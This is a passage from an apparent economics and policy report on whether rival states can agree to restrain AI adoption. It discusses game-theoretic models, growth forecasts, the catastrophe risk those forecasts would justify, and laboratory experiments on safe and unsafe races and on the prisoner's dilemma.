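Suppose the premium in the illustrative model is the same for both states, but each has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of it. A state whose estimate is above 3 adopts AI regardless of what its rival does. A state whose estimate is just below 3 restrains itself only if it is almost certain that its rival will too. But the rival's estimate is about as likely to be above 3 as below it, so the state can be only about 50% sure, and it adopts. A state with a slightly lower estimate can foresee this, and the same reasoning applies to it.

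The process stops when the required trust falls to 50%, because a state exactly at the cutoff thinks its rival equally likely to be on either side. Setting the formula for required trust equal to one half gives

(G − (k2 − k1)) / (2k1 − k2) = 1/2, so G = k2/2.

Restraint therefore survives only up to a premium of 2, instead of 3. Between 1 and 2, the errors make restraint more stable. A state with a premium just above 1 needs almost no trust in the other state to restrain itself, and extending this reasoning step by step to higher premiums rules out mutual adoption until the premium reaches 2.

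This is a *global game*, in which players receive noisy signals about which game they are in. *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) proved that in games with two players and two choices, vanishingly small noise forces the players to make the *risk-dominant* choice. In a symmetric game, this is the choice a player would make if the other were equally likely to make either choice.

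This cutoff depends on two dangers that do not affect the temptation to defect from a fully trusted agreement. If k2 rises from 4 to 5, the cutoff rises from 2 to 2.5, so evidence that a race would be especially dangerous helps to sustain restraint. If being left behind causes an extra loss of 1 unit that adopting would have prevented, the cutoff falls from 2 to 1.5.

If one adopter creates a 10% chance of catastrophe and two create a 13% chance, the growth premium at which restraint fails drops from 3.3 percentage points a year to about 2.2, under log utility and the same 20-year conversion. With γ = 2, it drops from 5.5 to 2.9.

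*The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (Acharya and Ramsay, 2013) applies the idea to two countries that are unsure whether they are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In one example, one country knows the truth and the other receives a signal that is at most slightly wrong. Both may be certain that they are in an assurance game, and certain that the other is certain, yet they still defect because they are no longer certain at some higher level of "I know that you know". Restraint fails throughout the assurance game because Acharya and Ramsay assume payoffs that always make defection risk-dominant. These payoffs correspond to premiums between 2 and 3 in the illustrative model.

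They also find that talk is much less useful than Baliga and Sjöström suggest. If only one country can speak and it has a finite set of messages, talk changes nothing. If each country can send one of two messages, talk still fails when the required trust is above seven-eighths and each side always prefers its rival to cooperate. Announcements carry information in Baliga and Sjöström's model because the states want different things from talking, whereas two states estimating the same fact both want to say whatever will make the other hold back.

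Which result applies depends on why governments disagree about growth. Diplomacy can help more if they differ in how much they need the income. If they have only read different forecasts, a joint estimate that each knows the other accepts would be more useful than reassurance. It would remove each government's doubt about the other's estimate. Restraint would again be possible up to a premium of 3, but mutual adoption would also again be possible at premiums between 1 and 2.

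### Not knowing who is ahead

A state may know what winning the race is worth without knowing whether it can win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. A *decisiveness* parameter, m, measures how reliably a small lead produces victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations, in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

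When neither state knows even its own capability, the risk falls quickly as luck matters more. The table applies Emery-Xu and colleagues' formula to two states with the highest possible enmity and capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Decisiveness | Chance of winning with a lead of 0.2 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 100% | 50% |
| 5 | 73% | 31% |
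| 2 | 60% | 0% |

When each state knows only its own capability, the race is at least as dangerous as when neither state's capability is known. A state that learns it is weak cuts corners to compensate. When both states know both capabilities, close rivals cut more corners, as in the original model, but rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, full information is more dangerous only if decisiveness is above about 6, so Armstrong and colleagues' warning against sharing information holds only when a small lead is nearly sure to win.

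Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with weapons programmes and the space race. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages, but gave no proof. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. South Africa, by contrast, built nuclear weapons in secret and avoided a race with rivals who did not know how far behind they were. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model. The cases show that each effect is plausible, but each case has other possible explanations.

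Roussel and colleagues find that doubt about whether a race can be won widens the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. They measure this uncertainty with σ, the inverse of decisiveness. For two evenly matched states competing for everything, raising σ from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts the chance that a racer beats a pausing rival from 82% to 68%. At the higher σ, a mutual pause is stable if catastrophe is at least about 0.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, compared with 1.6 times at the lower σ. The threshold above which each state pauses even if its rival races falls from 8.9 times to about 2.2.

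The same uncertainty can lead a laggard to join a pause. In the earlier example of a leader with an 88% chance of winning, the laggard raced unless catastrophe was at least 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. With σ at 0.2 and the same gap in capability, it joins a mutual pause when that ratio reaches about 1.6. When the race is less predictable, the laggard has a better chance of winning without cutting corners, so it gains less by cutting them.

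Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible at all. But in their formulas one state always wins, so σ measures luck instead. Doubt about feasibility has a weaker effect. If superintelligence has only a 50% chance of being possible, both the expected gain from building it and the expected danger are halved, so a premium that exceeded the danger still exceeds it. The doubt discourages a state only because the state might spend heavily on a project that produces nothing.

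They also conjecture that pauses would be more stable if states knew less about their relative positions. Emery-Xu and colleagues' results suggest that this is true of decisive races but could be false of races where luck matters more. A government expects a decisive race if it thinks AI will speed up AI development enough to make a lead of months permanent. In that case, secrecy about capabilities may be safer, even though monitoring an agreement requires openness.

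### Waiting to find out

A state that expects its uncertainty to shrink has a reason to delay adoption even when adopting now looks worthwhile. Suppose a state would gain 5 units by adopting alone but sees a 30% chance that the technology is dangerous, in which case it would lose 10. Adopting now is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If a year of research would settle the question but reduce the gain by a tenth, waiting and adopting only if the technology proved safe would be worth 0.7 × 4.5 = 3.15. Economists call the difference the *option value* of waiting. In this example, the gain has to exceed 8.1 for adopting immediately to be better than waiting. Without the chance to learn, it would have to exceed only 3 for adoption to be worthwhile.

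A rival can take away the option to wait. If the rival might adopt first during the year, claiming the whole gain and exposing both states to the danger, waiting is better than defecting now only if the chance of that is below about 19%. Even if two equal rivals trust each other to wait, they will still compete for the gain afterwards. A 50% chance of winning it lowers the value of waiting to 1.6, less than the 2 from defecting now. If the runner-up were sure to get 70% of the winner's gain, waiting would be worth 2.7 and both would prefer it. An agreement to delay therefore has to settle who benefits when the delay ends.

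Learning also has diminishing returns. Roussel and colleagues expect a pause to remain rational only while the gain from further safety work exceeds the gain from pre-empting the rival. In Tan's model the rival is already about to deploy, so by that standard a pause is no longer rational.

Without a rival, the case for patience can be very strong. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) find that a technology that would speed up economic growth may deserve slower adoption. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can switch from an old technology to a new one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors would then be unable to switch back. As years pass without a disaster, a planner becomes more confident in the technology and adopts it more widely.

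Acemoglu and Lensman give an example in which there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming and, if it is, it arrives after 20 years on average. Any sector using the technology has a 50% chance of being unable to abandon it, and damage ranges from one to five times the sector's output. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the technology raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption should take almost 60 years.

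One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it, so the potential damage grows at the same rate as the benefits. The other is that faster growth gives the distant future more weight, so a short delay gives up relatively little. At the 4% discount rate in the example, permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year and grows with the technology has a present value of 71 units if growth is 2.6%, and 500 if it is 3.8%.

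The result holds only if a disaster would do large damage. If the damage to a sector would be less than what the technology produces there, faster growth calls for faster adoption. The model also requires the growth rate to stay below the discount rate, so it does not cover growth of 10% or 30% a year. Much of the effect in the example arises because 3.8% is so close to 4%. The model also assumes that the planner learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. If the dangers appear only in use, a complete halt would teach the planner little, and limited trials would be better.

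Acemoglu and Lensman model a planner with no rival. But they find that firms adopt too early if they bear only part of the damage, and a state that ignores harm abroad would make the same mistake. Competition would also undermine their second reason for patience, because a short delay is no longer a small loss if it means losing first place. They propose barring the technology only from the sectors where it could do the most harm, until the risk is low enough. This might suit rivals better than a general halt, since both could keep growing in other sectors.

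Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, finds that rules applied after harm occurs, particularly liability, often work better than advance restrictions. If courts can make the responsible company pay, this finding weakens the case for waiting. It is much less relevant to a catastrophe that nobody survives, or to a government that no court can compel.

Waiting can also undermine restraint by revealing that growth would be faster than expected. Suppose two states think the premium is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3.3. They act on the average of 1.9, which puts them in an assurance game with a required trust of 45%. If they learn from research that the premium is 0.5, they restrain without any agreement. If they learn that it is 3.3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the agreement collapses unless they already have a way to enforce it. The best time to create inspections and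 penalties is before either side knows how much it would gain by evading them.

### Which doubt matters most

For two governments of equal standing, doubt about each other's estimates can easily outweigh a shared doubt about growth. The earlier gamble was between 1 and 9 extra points of growth a year. With a γ of 2 and a chance of catastrophe of 10% from one adopter and 13% from two, a certain premium of 5 points would be just below the 5.5 at which defection dominates. Shared doubt about growth makes the gamble worth only as much as a certain 3.5 points, so restraint looks safer. But if the governments' private estimates differ even slightly, the cutoff falls to 2.9, which is below 3.5, and restraint fails.

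Private estimates of the growth premium matter most when the premium is between 2.9 and 5.5 points. Below 2.9, restraint survives small errors about a common premium, but it may not survive the spiral that Baliga and Sjöström describe. Above 5.5, better information about the other side's beliefs cannot help sustain restraint. Uncertainty that both sides share matters most when much of the expected gain comes from a small chance of explosive growth. It can make governments more or less willing to restrain themselves, depending on whether they want higher living standards or power.

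Doubt about capabilities matters more when the winner gets most of the gains, and it favours restraint if luck could still decide the race. The prospect of learning more matters most when the harm would be irreversible and research could reveal it before a rival could act. A leader with a secure lead of several years can safely wait to find out. Two rivals a few months apart can do so only if each can see that the other is waiting and each expects a share of the gains afterwards.

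## How large economists and AI researchers expect the premium to be

Published forecasts of how much AI will add to yearly growth range from less than 0.1 to about 30 percentage points. By the same 20-year conversion as before, a state that believed the lowest forecast would not adopt AI alone even at a 1% risk of catastrophe, while a state that believed the highest might accept a 50% risk. None of the forecasters tried to measure the growth premium itself, so their figures need adjusting before we can use them to determine which game two states are in.

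### A survey of economists and AI experts

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took eight hours to answer on average. Respondents first forecast US growth, then forecast it again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, research that once took years takes months or days, and robots can work in any home or factory.

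The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth.

| Group | Expected, 2025–29 | Expected, 2045–49 | Rapid AI progress, 2025–29 | Rapid AI progress, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

On average, the economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance and moderate progress a 47% chance. They expect AI to improve a great deal, yet their growth forecast is only about half a percentage point higher than those of most governments and banks. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, lists their reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, power plants and data centres take years to build, and ageing populations and trade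 wars could offset some of the gains.

One extra point of growth still adds up over decades, and the economists' forecasts imply a US economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 with rapid AI progress, compared with $43.7 trillion otherwise. The economists are also very unsure. Their typical 80% range for growth in the late 2040s under rapid progress is 1% to 7%, and the AI experts' is 2.3% to 9.3%.

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have kept their forecasts too close to past growth rates, which the survey displayed prominently. AI has also advanced considerably since the survey. But a separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid progress was more likely and still forecast much the same growth.

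### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects forecasts from banks, universities and research institutes. Cunningham has argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve and much less about what a given level of AI would do to the economy.

Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the variance in the economists' forecasts for 2030. About 79% of the variance comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI progress. Another 16% comes from disagreement between economists about that growth, and 0.3% comes from disagreement about how likely each level is. The rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty about how far AI will progress.

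Both findings could be right, because they concern different people. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the gap between low and high published forecasts largely to a disagreement between AI researchers, who expect artificial general intelligence, and economists, who mostly don't. The economists in the survey all had to imagine the same three levels of AI, although they could still have interpreted the description of rapid progress differently.

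Two governments would share most of this uncertainty. But the variance figures imply that economists' central forecasts have a standard deviation of about 0.6 points a year, so governments with different advisers could disagree about the premium. If they disagree about how quickly an economy can absorb AI, inspecting each other's AI systems will not resolve it.

### From 0.07 points to 30% growth

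Cunningham's collection shows how widely the published forecasts vary.

| Forecast | Effect on annual growth | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu (2024) | adds 0.07 points | AI takes over 4.6% of tasks within ten years |
| Penn Wharton (2025) | adds 0.15 points | AI lowers the cost of existing work but creates no new products |
| OECD (2025) | adds 0.4–1.3 points | adoption is wide in economies with large finance and technology sectors |
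| Goldman Sachs (2023) | adds 1.5 points | AI spreads as widely as the electric motor and the personal computer did |
| Korinek and Suh (2024) | raises growth to 18% | AI can do all work within 20 years |
| Epoch AI (2025) | raises growth to 30% | the AI workforce expands with computing power |

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI could affect about 20% of tasks in the US economy and that companies would find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Automation saves 27% of the labour cost of each task. Because labour is only part of the cost of production, productivity rises by at most 0.71% over the decade. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put other numbers into the same formula, as MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* explains. Their median estimate is 0.68 percentage points a year, almost ten times Acemoglu's annual rate.

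The explosive forecasts treat AI as a workforce. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes Epoch AI's GATE model, in which AI gradually becomes able to do more of the work people do. A country cannot double its human workforce in a year, but it can build more chips to run AI workers, whose output pays for still more chips. With the model's default settings, annual growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% once AI can do 50% to 70% of them.

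Sceptics reply that the tasks AI cannot do will hold back the rest. If AI designs a building in a minute, the builders will still need a year to build it. GATE allows for this, and Potlogea and Ho also added underinvestment in research, doubtful investors and workers who cannot change jobs. Growth in the model still reached 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

Even so, they do not believe the model's default numbers. It predicted growth of 23% in 2027, which they call extremely unlikely, and implied that the world should have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. They conclude only that nobody should be confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain.

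The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI's abilities are already exploding. They nevertheless consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI can produce, instead of on land or human company.
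- Customers can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology itself improves explosively.

The last condition could matter most. Discovery has always depended on the number of human researchers, but AI researchers could multiply as fast as computing power (AI Frontiers, *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). In May 2026 AI Frontiers reported no clear rise in scientific productivity. Later that year, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), pointed to AI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, and to coding tools that speed up AI research itself.

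Automating research might still not be enough to make growth fast. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Jones and Tonetti in which AI can automate both production and research, but growth stays slow because human labour improves slowly and the other tasks depend on it. Another 2026 model in the same review allows runaway growth despite such bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

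*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, covers most of this range in three scenarios. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030. In the extreme one, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work and growth reaches 15% a year. *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) reports that GDP in January 2030 is 1.6%, 8% and 32% higher in the three scenarios than it would be without AI. Spread over four years, that is about 0.4, 2 and 7 percentage points of extra growth a year. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the working paper, also calculated how much extinction risk growth could justify, but Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026) notes that the scenarios leave out catastrophic risk.

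### What AI has added so far

The measured effect is small and comes mainly from investment in data centres and a rise in share prices. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to estimate that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. Spending on data centres was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP, but imported equipment, which does not count towards US output, accounted for about 1% of GDP. Including the effect of higher share prices brings the total to about 0.6%.

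These figures are one-off increases in the level of output, so they cannot be read as growth premiums. They also exclude any gain in productivity, which Furman thinks has begun but calls "debatable and not large". Carollo and colleagues also find little effect on productivity so far, and attribute most of the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a productivity measure that removes the effect of working people and machines harder. This measure rose only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour rose about 2.5%.

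This evidence fits the low forecasts better, but it doesn't refute the high ones, in which growth accelerates once AI can do much more of the work. A government deciding whether to restrain its use of AI cares about the years ahead, and by the time explosive growth appeared in the statistics, its rival might already have a large lead.

### Why a forecast is not the growth premium

The growth premium is the difference between a state's growth if it adopts AI alone and its growth under mutual restraint. Forecasters usually compare future growth with past trends or with a world without AI. Two states that agreed to hold back more advanced systems would presumably keep the AI they already had, so they would get part of the forecast growth anyway.

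In Karger and colleagues' scenarios, economists expect annual growth of 2.0% up to 2030 if AI progress is slow, 2.6% if it is moderate and 3.3% if it is rapid. Moving from slow to rapid progress therefore adds 1.3 points a year, and moving from moderate to rapid adds 0.7. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a "Tool World" with an "Agent World", in which AI agents do much of the work, including research. Where agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, growth is at least 25 points higher by 2045. That difference is closer to the dividend both states would forgo under lasting abstention than to the gain from adopting alone.

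Most forecasters also assume, at least implicitly, that other countries adopt AI. Some of the growth they predict for the United States would come from selling AI abroad, buying cheaper goods from countries that use it, and using ideas that foreign AI helped to discover. A lone adopter would get fewer of these benefits from its rival. GATE is the most extreme case because it models the whole world under a single planner, with no rival.

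A rival that restrained its own use of AI would still share in the adopter's gains if it imported cheaper goods or copied new products. As the rival caught up, the adopter would also lose some of the profit it made from being the only seller. In a Financial Times survey of 94 economists, reported by 冷眸 (2026) in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, 54% expected many or nearly all G20 economies to gain significantly from AI over the next decade. Companies can buy AI services without developing a leading model, and Carollo and colleagues note that open models, many of them Chinese, are improving quickly. Davidson also argues that technology will spread unless the leader works hard to prevent it.

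However, the spillovers are uneven. In Cunningham's collection, the OECD expects gains in several other G7 economies to be up to 50% smaller than in the United States and Britain. A lone adopter would also face less competition when selling AI services to the rest of the world. A forecast is therefore a rough guide to how large the premium could be, but the true figure is probably lower.

One survey question came close to measuring what a state gains by accelerating alone. It asked economists about a "Manhattan Project for AI", in which the US government would spend about $120 billion a year on AI research and infrastructure. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they expected the project to add 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030, the same as a programme to retrain displaced workers. The scenario did not include restraint by China, and the project would be small next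 to the $448 billion that five large technology companies invested in 2025. But if the premium from accelerating were only 0.2 points a year, it would justify a risk of only about 0.7%.

### The risk that a premium would justify

The next table, calculated for this report, shows the highest chance of catastrophe at which a state would adopt AI alone, if doing so raised its growth for 20 years and the state trusted its rival to hold back.

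| Premium, points a year | A forecast of similar size | Highest risk, log utility | Highest risk, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Acemoglu, Penn Wharton | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1 | economists, if AI progress is rapid | 3% | 3% |
| 3 | growth of 5% instead of 2% | 9% | 7% |
| 10 | growth of 12% instead of 2% | 25% | 13% |
| 30 | GATE's default settings | 50% | 14% |

When the premium is above 10 percentage points, the acceptable risk depends more on how people value extra income than on the forecast of the premium. With a γ of 2, raising the premium from 10 to 30 points increases the acceptable risk by less than 2 percentage points.

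The justified risk also depends on how long the advantage lasts. If the faster growth lasted only five years, perhaps because the rival caught up or the agreement was for a short delay, a premium of 10 points would justify a risk of 8% under log utility and 6% with a γ of 2.

### Expert estimates of the danger

The surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite imply that AI researchers' median answer was around 10% or lower, while Musk and Amodei have both said 10% or more.

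These estimates cover the danger from AI as the world is developing it, with several companies and countries competing, and they do not refer to a 20-year period. The table uses the 20-year risk that a single state would create by adopting AI while its rival held back. That risk could be lower, since a state without a competitor has less reason to neglect safety. If it were 5% instead of 10%, a premium of 3 points would be enough to make defection dominant.

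The growth and risk estimates should also be for the same scenario. Suppose an economist puts the overall chance of catastrophe at 1% but thinks it is possible only if AI progress is rapid. If rapid progress has a 14% chance, the risk given rapid progress is about 7%. The 1.3 percentage points of growth that economists expect from rapid rather than slow progress would justify a risk of only about 4%, so this economist would favour mutual restraint in the rapid scenario despite the low overall risk.

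### Which beliefs lead to which game

The next table combines the two beliefs using the same 20-year calculation. It assumes that a second adopter adds little danger and that the rivalry is strong enough for both states to prefer mutual restraint to mutual adoption.

| Premium, points a year | Risk of 1% | Risk of 5% | Risk of 10% | Risk of 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | prisoner's dilemma | assurance game | assurance game | assurance game |
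| 3 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | assurance game | assurance game |
| 10 or 30 | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma | prisoner's dilemma under log utility, assurance game if γ = 2 |

Other assumptions would change some of these results. Two states that expected 10 points of growth at a 1% risk would be in deadlock unless each minded the other's gain enough to cancel out most of its own. At a premium of 1 point, if a state's own adoption would add more than about 3 percentage points to the risk, it would hold back whatever its rival did, and the game would be harmony.

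A low growth forecast does not by itself imply an assurance game. Someone who doubts that AI will do much for growth may also doubt that it could cause a catastrophe. If the premium is 0.1 points a year and the risk is 0.1%, defection is still dominant, although neither side gains much from it. The case for an assurance game is strongest for someone who takes the danger seriously and expects economies to absorb AI slowly, as many of the surveyed economists do.

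Leaders act on the premium they expect, and the heads of AI companies have forecast far more growth than economists have. Moll and Imas report that Amodei has said AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Compared with growth of 2%, that is a premium of 8 to 13 points, which would justify a risk of 21–30% under log utility or 12–13% with a γ of 2. A government that believed this forecast and put the risk at 10% would be in a prisoner's dilemma.

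Musk's forecasts for 2027 and for the 2030s lead to different games. In September 2026 Musk predicted that AI could raise US growth in 2027 from 2% to about 4%, according to The News International's *Elon Musk’s 2027 AI forecast* (2026). The Federal Reserve's median forecast was 2.4%. An extra 2 percentage points a year for 20 years would justify a risk of 5–6%, so at a 10% risk the game would be an assurance game. But Musk has also endorsed a prediction by the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas that the economy could double every year in the 2030s. Growth anywhere near that rate would make the game a prisoner's dilemma at the same 10% risk.

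Moll and Imas suspect that people in the industry extrapolate from their own surroundings, where AI has changed work quickly, to the wider economy, where it has changed work much less. They also mention motivated reasoning. They have bet that US growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033. A government persuaded by the companies would defect now, even if the companies turned out to be wrong. A rival that listened to economists instead would prefer mutual restraint but could not rely on it.

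## What laboratory experiments show about temptation and trust

We can use growth forecasts to work out which game two governments are in only if people respond to payoffs roughly as game theory assumes. Experimenters test this assumption by having volunteers play the games for money and changing the payoffs. Few of them have found the sharp switch in behavior that the theory predicts. Many people cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, and many defect in an assurance game.

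### A race between safe and unsafe development

The closest laboratory test of an AI race is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They recruited 471 people online in 2024 and 2025, of whom 340 finished. Each person played a company racing one rival to develop a technology. In every round, each company chose either Safe development, which moved it 1 step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

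Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. Only the winner faced this risk, which was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%.

Suppose each player decides at the start to play always Safe or always Unsafe. Two Safe players can expect 59 points each, and two Unsafe players 68 each before allowing for the setback. A lone Unsafe player can expect 121.6 before the setback, and the Safe rival 5.4. If the maximum risk is r, an Unsafe player facing a Safe rival can expect 121.6(1 − r) after allowing for the setback. This exceeds 59 when r is below 51.5%, and mutual Unsafe play is then the only equilibrium. An Unsafe player facing an Unsafe rival can expect 68(1 − r), which falls below 5.4 when r is above 92.1%, and mutual Safe play is then the only equilibrium. Between these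 two thresholds the players are in an assurance game, where mutual Safe play and mutual Unsafe play are both equilibria.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Equilibrium | Required trust | Unsafe choices made |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109 | 61 | both Unsafe | no trust is enough | 64% |
| 60% | 49 | 27 | both Safe, or both Unsafe | 68% | 56% |
| 90% | 12 | 7 | both Safe, or both Unsafe | 3% | 56% |

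Fernández Domingos and Han predicted in advance that players would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. Players were no safer at 90%, even though the required trust falls from 68% at the lower risk to 3% at the higher one. The 10% treatment, which the experimenters added later, made players somewhat less safe.

The theory predicts behaviour no better when players can react to each other. Always playing Safe is then no longer an equilibrium, because a player who plays Unsafe once and then copies a Safe rival wins by half a step. In a nine-round race, that player can expect about 99 points even when the maximum risk is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that players should persistently play Unsafe when the maximum risk is 10% or 60%, and should start Safe and then copy their rival when it is 90%. Theory therefore predicts that behaviour changes between 60% and 90% but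 not between 10% and 60%, the opposite of what happened in the experiment.

Attitudes to risk did not explain the choices either. Before the race, each player picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. Players who picked the riskier gambles were no more likely to choose Unsafe.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they had not predicted. In the clearest one, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. In the type of regression they had registered in advance, the odds were only about a third higher, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

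The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players chose Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe next, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. After a player chose Unsafe against a Safe rival, being behind was instead associated with a lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe next. Players whose first move was Unsafe also tended to choose Unsafe more often later. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these patterns as cause and effect.

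The experiment varied the risk but kept the prize for winning fixed, so it tests how people respond to risk. Raising the maximum risk from 10% to 60% turned the game from a narrow deadlock into an assurance game, but it reduced Unsafe choices by only eight percentage points. If governments behaved the same way, a payoff that crossed a threshold would make restraint possible but not common. Each side's first move and the other's response could matter at least as much as the exact size of the payoffs.

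The risk also fell only on the player who took it. At a maximum risk of 90%, a Safe player could let an Unsafe rival win, and the rival would probably lose everything while the Safe player lost nothing more. A state cannot escape an AI catastrophe by losing the race. If the danger were shared, people might be less careful once their rival was Unsafe, because losing would no longer protect them. They might also be more careful, because their own recklessness would harm someone else. The experiment cannot show which effect would be larger.

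### Changing the payoffs in a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, players who cared only about their own money would always defect, however little they gained by it. Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016), in *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner’s Dilemma*, tested this with 348 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who each made a single choice. Defecting against a cooperator paid $7, cooperating with a defector paid $1, and mutual defection paid $2 each. The payoff for mutual cooperation was $3, $4, $5 or $6, depending on the session. Players then guessed how many others had cooperated, and earned extra money if they were close.

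| Payoff for mutual cooperation | Gain from defecting against a cooperator | Cooperation rate | Average guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $4 | 23% | 32% |
| $4 | $3 | 34% | 43% |
| $5 | $2 | 51% | 48% |
| $6 | $1 | 60% | 58% |

Cooperation more than doubled even though defection was always the dominant strategy. In the illustrative two-state model, raising the payoff for mutual cooperation by a dollar is equivalent to raising both shared risk costs, k1 and k2, by one unit while the growth premium stays the same. Greater danger could therefore make restraint more common even if the premium still exceeded k1.

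The reason may be that players tended to cooperate when they expected others to. Of those who guessed that fewer than 10% of the others would cooperate, 4% cooperated, compared with all 12 of those who guessed 90% or more. These players acted as if they were in an assurance game, presumably because they valued something besides their own money, such as fairness or the other person's earnings. Some may also have assumed that others would choose as they did. But 199 other people read the instructions and guessed how the players had behaved, without playing. They also expected more cooperation when it paid more, so the players' guesses were not just a by-product of their own choices.

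Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation both reduces the *temptation* to defect against a cooperator and increases what the players gain from cooperating instead of both defecting. A third incentive, the *loss from being exploited*, is what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. For two states considering AI, these incentives correspond to the attraction of adopting alone, the benefit of mutual restraint over mutual adoption, and the loss from holding back while a rival adopts.

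*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018) compared 96 prisoner's dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants. The loss from being exploited best explained differences in cooperation when people played once, while temptation best explained them when people played a known number of rounds. Writing for LSE, Mengel concluded that fear of exploitation prevents cooperation more often than greed does, and that policymakers should concentrate on making cooperation less risky. One example was the British game show *Golden Balls*, in which two finalists each choose to split or steal a jackpot. A finalist who steals from someone who splits wins everything, but a finalist whose opponent steals gets nothing whichever option they choose. The temptation is large and the loss from being exploited is zero, and contestants cooperated surprisingly often.

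Studies in a comparison like Mengel's differ in many ways besides their payoffs. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024) therefore changed each incentive separately in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, while keeping everything else the same. Their three experiments included a total of 1,993 people. The two main ones used eight games in which mutual cooperation always paid 500 points. Defecting against a cooperator paid 600 or 800, and mutual defection paid 200 or 400. The payoff for cooperating against a defector also varied, so that every combination of low and high incentives appeared once.

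In one experiment, students at the University of Nottingham and workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk played all eight games, without learning any results until the end. In the other, about 1,600 Mechanical Turk workers played one game each. For each incentive, the table shows the average cooperation rate in the four games where its value is low and in the four where it is high.

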